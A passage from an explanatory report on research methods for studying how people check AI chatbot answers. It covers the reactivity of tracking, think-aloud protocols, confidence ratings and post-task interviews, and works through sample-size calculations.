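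Observing people for longer gives the novelty time to wear off. *How we browse* (2021) used a browser extension to test whether people's activity changed over the days after they consented to tracking. Only 2 of 31 participants said afterward that they had changed their behavior, consistent with the activity data. But the study tracked everyone throughout, so it could not detect a change that began on the first day and lasted.

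Longer studies also give people practice. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unassisted workers' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third. The researchers attribute this to practice, though the rounds did not include exactly the same people. If checking changes over several weeks, it can be hard to tell whether people have forgotten they are being tracked or become better at the task.

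Researchers can measure reactivity more directly with a control group that is tracked less. They could ask everyone to agree to install an extension, then tell a random half that they don't need it. Both groups would be willing to be tracked, so a difference in their answers or the time they took would reflect the tracking itself. If they instead assigned the groups before mentioning the extension, the difference would also include the effect of people dropping out.

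The control group produces no record of the pages people opened, so researchers have to infer changes in checking from the answers and times. They would also need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 60%, with one answer per person.

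## Do thinking aloud and step-by-step tracking alter checking?

Thinking aloud slows people down without making their answers much better or worse on average, but that doesn't show whether it makes them check more. People who have to voice every thought may look more closely at an AI's answer just to have something to say. Thinking aloud is a form of process tracing, which records the steps of a decision as a person makes it. Researchers can also hide information until people click on it, ask for repeated confidence ratings, or interrupt people to ask what they are thinking. These methods can reveal doubts and mental checks that logs miss, but they can also change what people do. AI studies that use them usually lack an untraced group for comparison.

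### Reporting thoughts and explaining them

In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the effect of talking depends on what people are asked to say. Much of our thinking is already in words, and saying it out loud takes little extra effort. Putting an image or a vague impression into words slows people down, but in theory they still have the same thoughts in the same order. Explaining or justifying a decision, however, can change what people do next, because they have to find or invent a reason, which brings new information to mind.

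Suppose a chatbot says a bridge opened in 1932, but the source next to it gives 1934. A participant who is thinking aloud might say "1932, okay" and move on. If the researcher then asks why they believe the date, they may look at the source for the first time. The question prompted that check, but the researcher could mistake it for the participant's normal behavior.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the task silently. Plain thinking aloud had practically no effect on accuracy (r = −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Every type of reporting tended to slow people down.

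Thinking aloud can change performance for some people or on some tasks even when its average effect is near zero. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment by Fox and Charness with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns. Thinking aloud raised older adults' scores by the equivalent of 11 IQ points, but did not help younger adults and had no effect on three other tasks.

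In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the comparison group 53%, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, at 125.1 seconds per problem compared with 117.7.

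This comparison is smaller than it looks, because the silent group worked on only three of the 20 sets of problems, and only 96 of the 640 speaking participants had those sets. Wurgaft and colleagues also excluded attempts in which a speaking participant said nothing relevant, but had no equivalent rule for the silent group. If the people who said little were also trying less hard, excluding them made the speaking group look better, and talking may lower performance by more than four percentage points.

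### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question

Solving a Game of 24 problem requires thinking, but a chatbot user can accept an answer without thinking about it. Ericsson and Simon's theory concerns whether talking changes the thoughts people would have had anyway, so it is of little help when a user would have had hardly any. Being told to keep talking could lead such a user to read the answer twice, notice an odd detail and open the source.

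Accuracy is also a poor way to detect a change in checking. Suppose thinking aloud raises the share of people who check from 30% to 40%, and a check raises the chance of a correct decision by 15 percentage points. Accuracy would rise by only 1.5 points. If about half of the decisions were correct to begin with, a study would need roughly 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If talking also distracted people enough to lower accuracy by 1.5 points, the two effects would cancel out, and accuracy would stay the same even though a third more people had checked.

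Thinking aloud also slows people down, which is a problem for studies that measure checking by reading time. The group that spoke during the Game of 24 took about 6% longer, and a similar delay in a study of AI answers could be mistaken for closer checking. An eye tracker might record longer looks for the same reason.

### Confidence ratings, closed boxes and pop-up questions

Many AI experiments ask people to rate their confidence after every answer. In one experiment that Double and Birney describe, students who did this solved more of Raven's puzzles than students who gave no ratings, and took no longer. In another, with older adults, giving ratings raised the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who weren't, even after the researchers accounted for ability.

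Such opposite effects could mislead researchers who study checking. Trattner's theory, for example, predicts that people who are confident in their ability to evaluate evidence will check more. If confidence ratings lead confident people to persist and others to give up, an experiment that uses these ratings could exaggerate this link.

The word "confident" seems to be part of the cause. In the first experiment of *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), confident people did better only in the groups that kept seeing the word. One of these groups rated how confident they were that two squares were the same color, which was irrelevant to the puzzles. Asking how "likely" an answer was to be correct weakened the effect somewhat. However, the second experiment excluded 41 of its 162 participants for solving two puzzles or fewer. If the ratings discouraged some people, this rule may have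 removed the people they affected most.

Some studies find no effect. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (2024) cites eight publications that support the idea that confidence ratings change performance and two that don't. One study in Double and Birney's review found no effect on general knowledge questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots than Raven's puzzles are. But it compared separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to give ratings or not.

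An information board is a grid of closed boxes, each hiding one piece of information, such as a source's date or author. People open a box by clicking on it or moving the cursor over it, and the software records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. The record is precise, but people have to work for information they could normally take in at a glance. They may open fewer boxes to save effort, or more because a closed box makes them curious. In He and Liu's experiment, hiding source details behind a button led people to open more sources.

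The natural comparison is with a group that sees all the information at once, but that group leaves no record of what its members looked at. Researchers could compare the two groups' decisions and times, or use eye tracking in both groups.

Thought probes are pop-up questions, such as "What were you just thinking about?", that appear at unpredictable moments. They record thoughts while people still remember them, but miss most of what happens between probes. If someone spends six seconds of a one-minute read doubting the answer, a single probe at a random moment has a 10% chance of catching it. More probes would catch more doubts but would also interrupt more reading. Asking "Were you wondering whether the answer is right?" can also prompt people to start wondering. To measure how probes affect checking, researchers could show them to a random half of participants and compare how many sources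 each half opens.

### What people say while they use AI

Thinking aloud can reveal different reasons for decisions that look identical in a log. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted strangers' incomes and occupations with an AI's help. When the AI's explanations showed how much each detail had contributed to its prediction, participants in 18 cases judged correctly on their own but then followed the AI's wrong prediction. In eight of these cases, they said they had little idea of the answer themselves. In six, they found the explanation convincing, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the AI anyway.

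Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may engage less with the AI when they aren't thinking aloud, especially when little is at stake. If so, silent users probably overrely more than these participants did. This strengthens the study's conclusion that the explanations led to overreliance, because they did so even among people who were talking through their decisions. But the study can't show how often ordinary users read the explanations.

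In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper. Each researcher thought aloud for 30 minutes over a video call and was then interviewed. From the recordings, the team could distinguish checks on whether a source was genuine from checks on whether it was authoritative, which would look the same in a click log. None of the participants who used Gemini used its double-check feature, so a log of that feature would have shown no checking. The team concludes that chatbots made checking harder by obscuring which sources they had used and misrepresenting what sources said.

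The team sensibly told participants that the study was about how they look for information, and revealed its interest in verification only in the interview. But the observer also asked participants during the task what they were doing and why, and according to Fox and colleagues' results, requests for explanations are the questions most likely to change how people perform. The team also chose tasks that gave people something to verify. The study is therefore better evidence of how researchers check than of how often they do.

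*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) also coded how closely people inspected the AI's work. Ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue analyzed their own images with Claude Science, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs analysis code. They thought aloud for about an hour while two of the researchers watched. The researchers then labeled relevant moments in the recordings.

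| Label | What the participant did | Events |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continued without inspecting an available result | 8 |
| Glance | Looked briefly, without adjusting or comparing anything | 104 |
| Close | Inspected deliberately, for example by zooming in or comparing | 75 |
| Iterative | Came back to inspect the same result again | 22 |

(One of the paper's tables lists only four events under "none", but the text gives eight, which matches its total of 209.)

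The 4% figure probably understates how often the biologists fail to inspect a result in ordinary work. Hugie and colleagues labeled only the moments they had picked out, not every result, and an observer is more likely to notice someone zooming in on an image than a result that nobody looks at. Nine of the ten participants had also taken part in earlier interviews that covered how they check results, and all ten knew they were being observed.

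The recordings reveal more about why checks succeed or fail. One biologist suspected a mistake, compared the agent's output with the raw image in a separate viewer, and concluded, "Sorry, my mistake. It's actually good." Another used the same viewer to examine unusually large cells that the agent had flagged and decided that "these are just big cells", but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding the cells' boundaries. A log of opened programs would record both checks but would not show that the first biologist had correctly settled a doubt and the second had explained away an error.

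Hugie and colleagues also found that people who inspected results more closely expected agents to be less helpful (a correlation of −0.83). With ten participants, this is only suggestive. The two researchers also divided most of the recordings between them, so some of the differences in how closely people seemed to inspect results may come from who labeled each recording.

### Writing thoughts down

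*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected thoughts from far more people by having them type notes. The 1,058 participants chatted with AI models about everyday tasks they chose themselves. They could attach private notes to any message, giving their reasons for sending it or their reactions to the AI's reply. The dataset contains 10,174 notes. The researchers found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the notes but only 450 in the messages sent to the AI, so conversation logs alone would have greatly understated people's dissatisfaction.

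The study itself may have caused some of that dissatisfaction. The researchers asked people to write where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, and told them they would evaluate the quality of the notes. This is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, and it could make people look for faults they would otherwise have ignored. Jin and colleagues say that reactivity "cannot be eliminated", and that the notes record thoughts as people reported them, not as they occurred. They suggest that people may adopt clearer or more extreme preferences because these are easier to write down.

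Researchers could still measure the size of the effect by giving a random group the same chat page without the note buttons, then comparing how often each group questions a reply or asks for a source. The existing labels are of limited use for studying checking because the reaction categories cover approval, partial satisfaction, relevance, style and scope, with no separate category for doubts about whether a reply is true.

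### How large a silent group would have to be

To find out whether thinking aloud changes checking, researchers need to randomly assign people to speak or stay silent, then record in the same way what both groups open. Suppose 30% of silent people check an answer and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40% among those who speak. With one answer per person, the usual approximation is:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6] ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

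The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The study would need about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total.

The think-aloud studies of AI use described above had 10, 16 and 26 participants. If Visani Scozzi and colleagues had added a silent group of 16, they could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to about 75%. These studies were designed to describe how people think, which doesn't require hundreds of participants, but they can't show that thinking aloud leaves checking unchanged.

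The split between groups matters as well as the total. Wurgaft and colleagues recruited 700 people, which would have been enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% if they had divided them equally. With 640 speaking and 60 silent, the chance of detecting that rise would be only about 36%.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not by much if the same people tend to check every time, as many did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. With six answers per person and a correlation of 0.6 between the same person's decisions to check, each group would still need about 235 people.

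Researchers would also have to keep everyone in the analysis, including people who hardly spoke. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded 99 of the 640 speaking participants entirely, or about 15%. If talking had no effect and 30% of each group checked, but only 10% of the quietest 15% did, excluding those quiet people from the speaking group would raise its checking rate to 33.5%. That increase would look like an effect of talking.

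### Transcribing and coding by machine

Think-aloud studies are usually small because someone has to transcribe and code hours of speech. Wurgaft and colleagues automated both tasks. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the arithmetic steps the person considered. Two researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in less than two hours for $74.

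The models agreed with the two researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other. Checking would probably be harder to code than arithmetic, because software can detect an impossible calculation but can't easily tell whether "hmm, 1932" expresses doubt. Researchers would need to compare machine labels with human labels for each kind of statement, especially rare kinds such as doubts about a source.

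Automated coding makes it affordable to collect speech from hundreds of people, but the silent group produces no speech to code. Comparing the two groups therefore requires a measure that works for both, such as the pages they open or the errors they reject. If the log misses a fifth of the checks in each group, a true rise from 30% to 40% will appear as a rise from 24% to 32%, and detecting it will take about 490 people per group instead of 350.

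### Asking after the task

People can also work silently and describe their thoughts afterward while watching a recording of their screen, as the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study did. This avoids interrupting the task. People may still behave differently if they know in advance that they will have to account for what they did, so researchers should announce this step only after the task. That works only once per participant, since people will expect the same questions in a second session.

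Memory is the main weakness. Someone who sees themselves pause over a paragraph about Brazil's population may say they were dividing the two numbers, either because they remember doing it or because that would explain the pause. If they have since learned that the answer was wrong, they may also recall more doubt than they felt. An open question, such as "What were you doing here?", is less likely to suggest a reply than "Were you checking this?"

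Researchers can test a person's memory against the log by asking, before playing the recording, which sources they opened and whether they opened them before or after accepting the answer. Someone who gets these details wrong probably can't reliably report a check they did entirely in their head.

One experiment can combine the two approaches by having the silent group report its thoughts afterward. But researchers couldn't attribute a difference in the number of reported doubts to speaking alone, because one group reports its thoughts as they occur and the other has to remember them.
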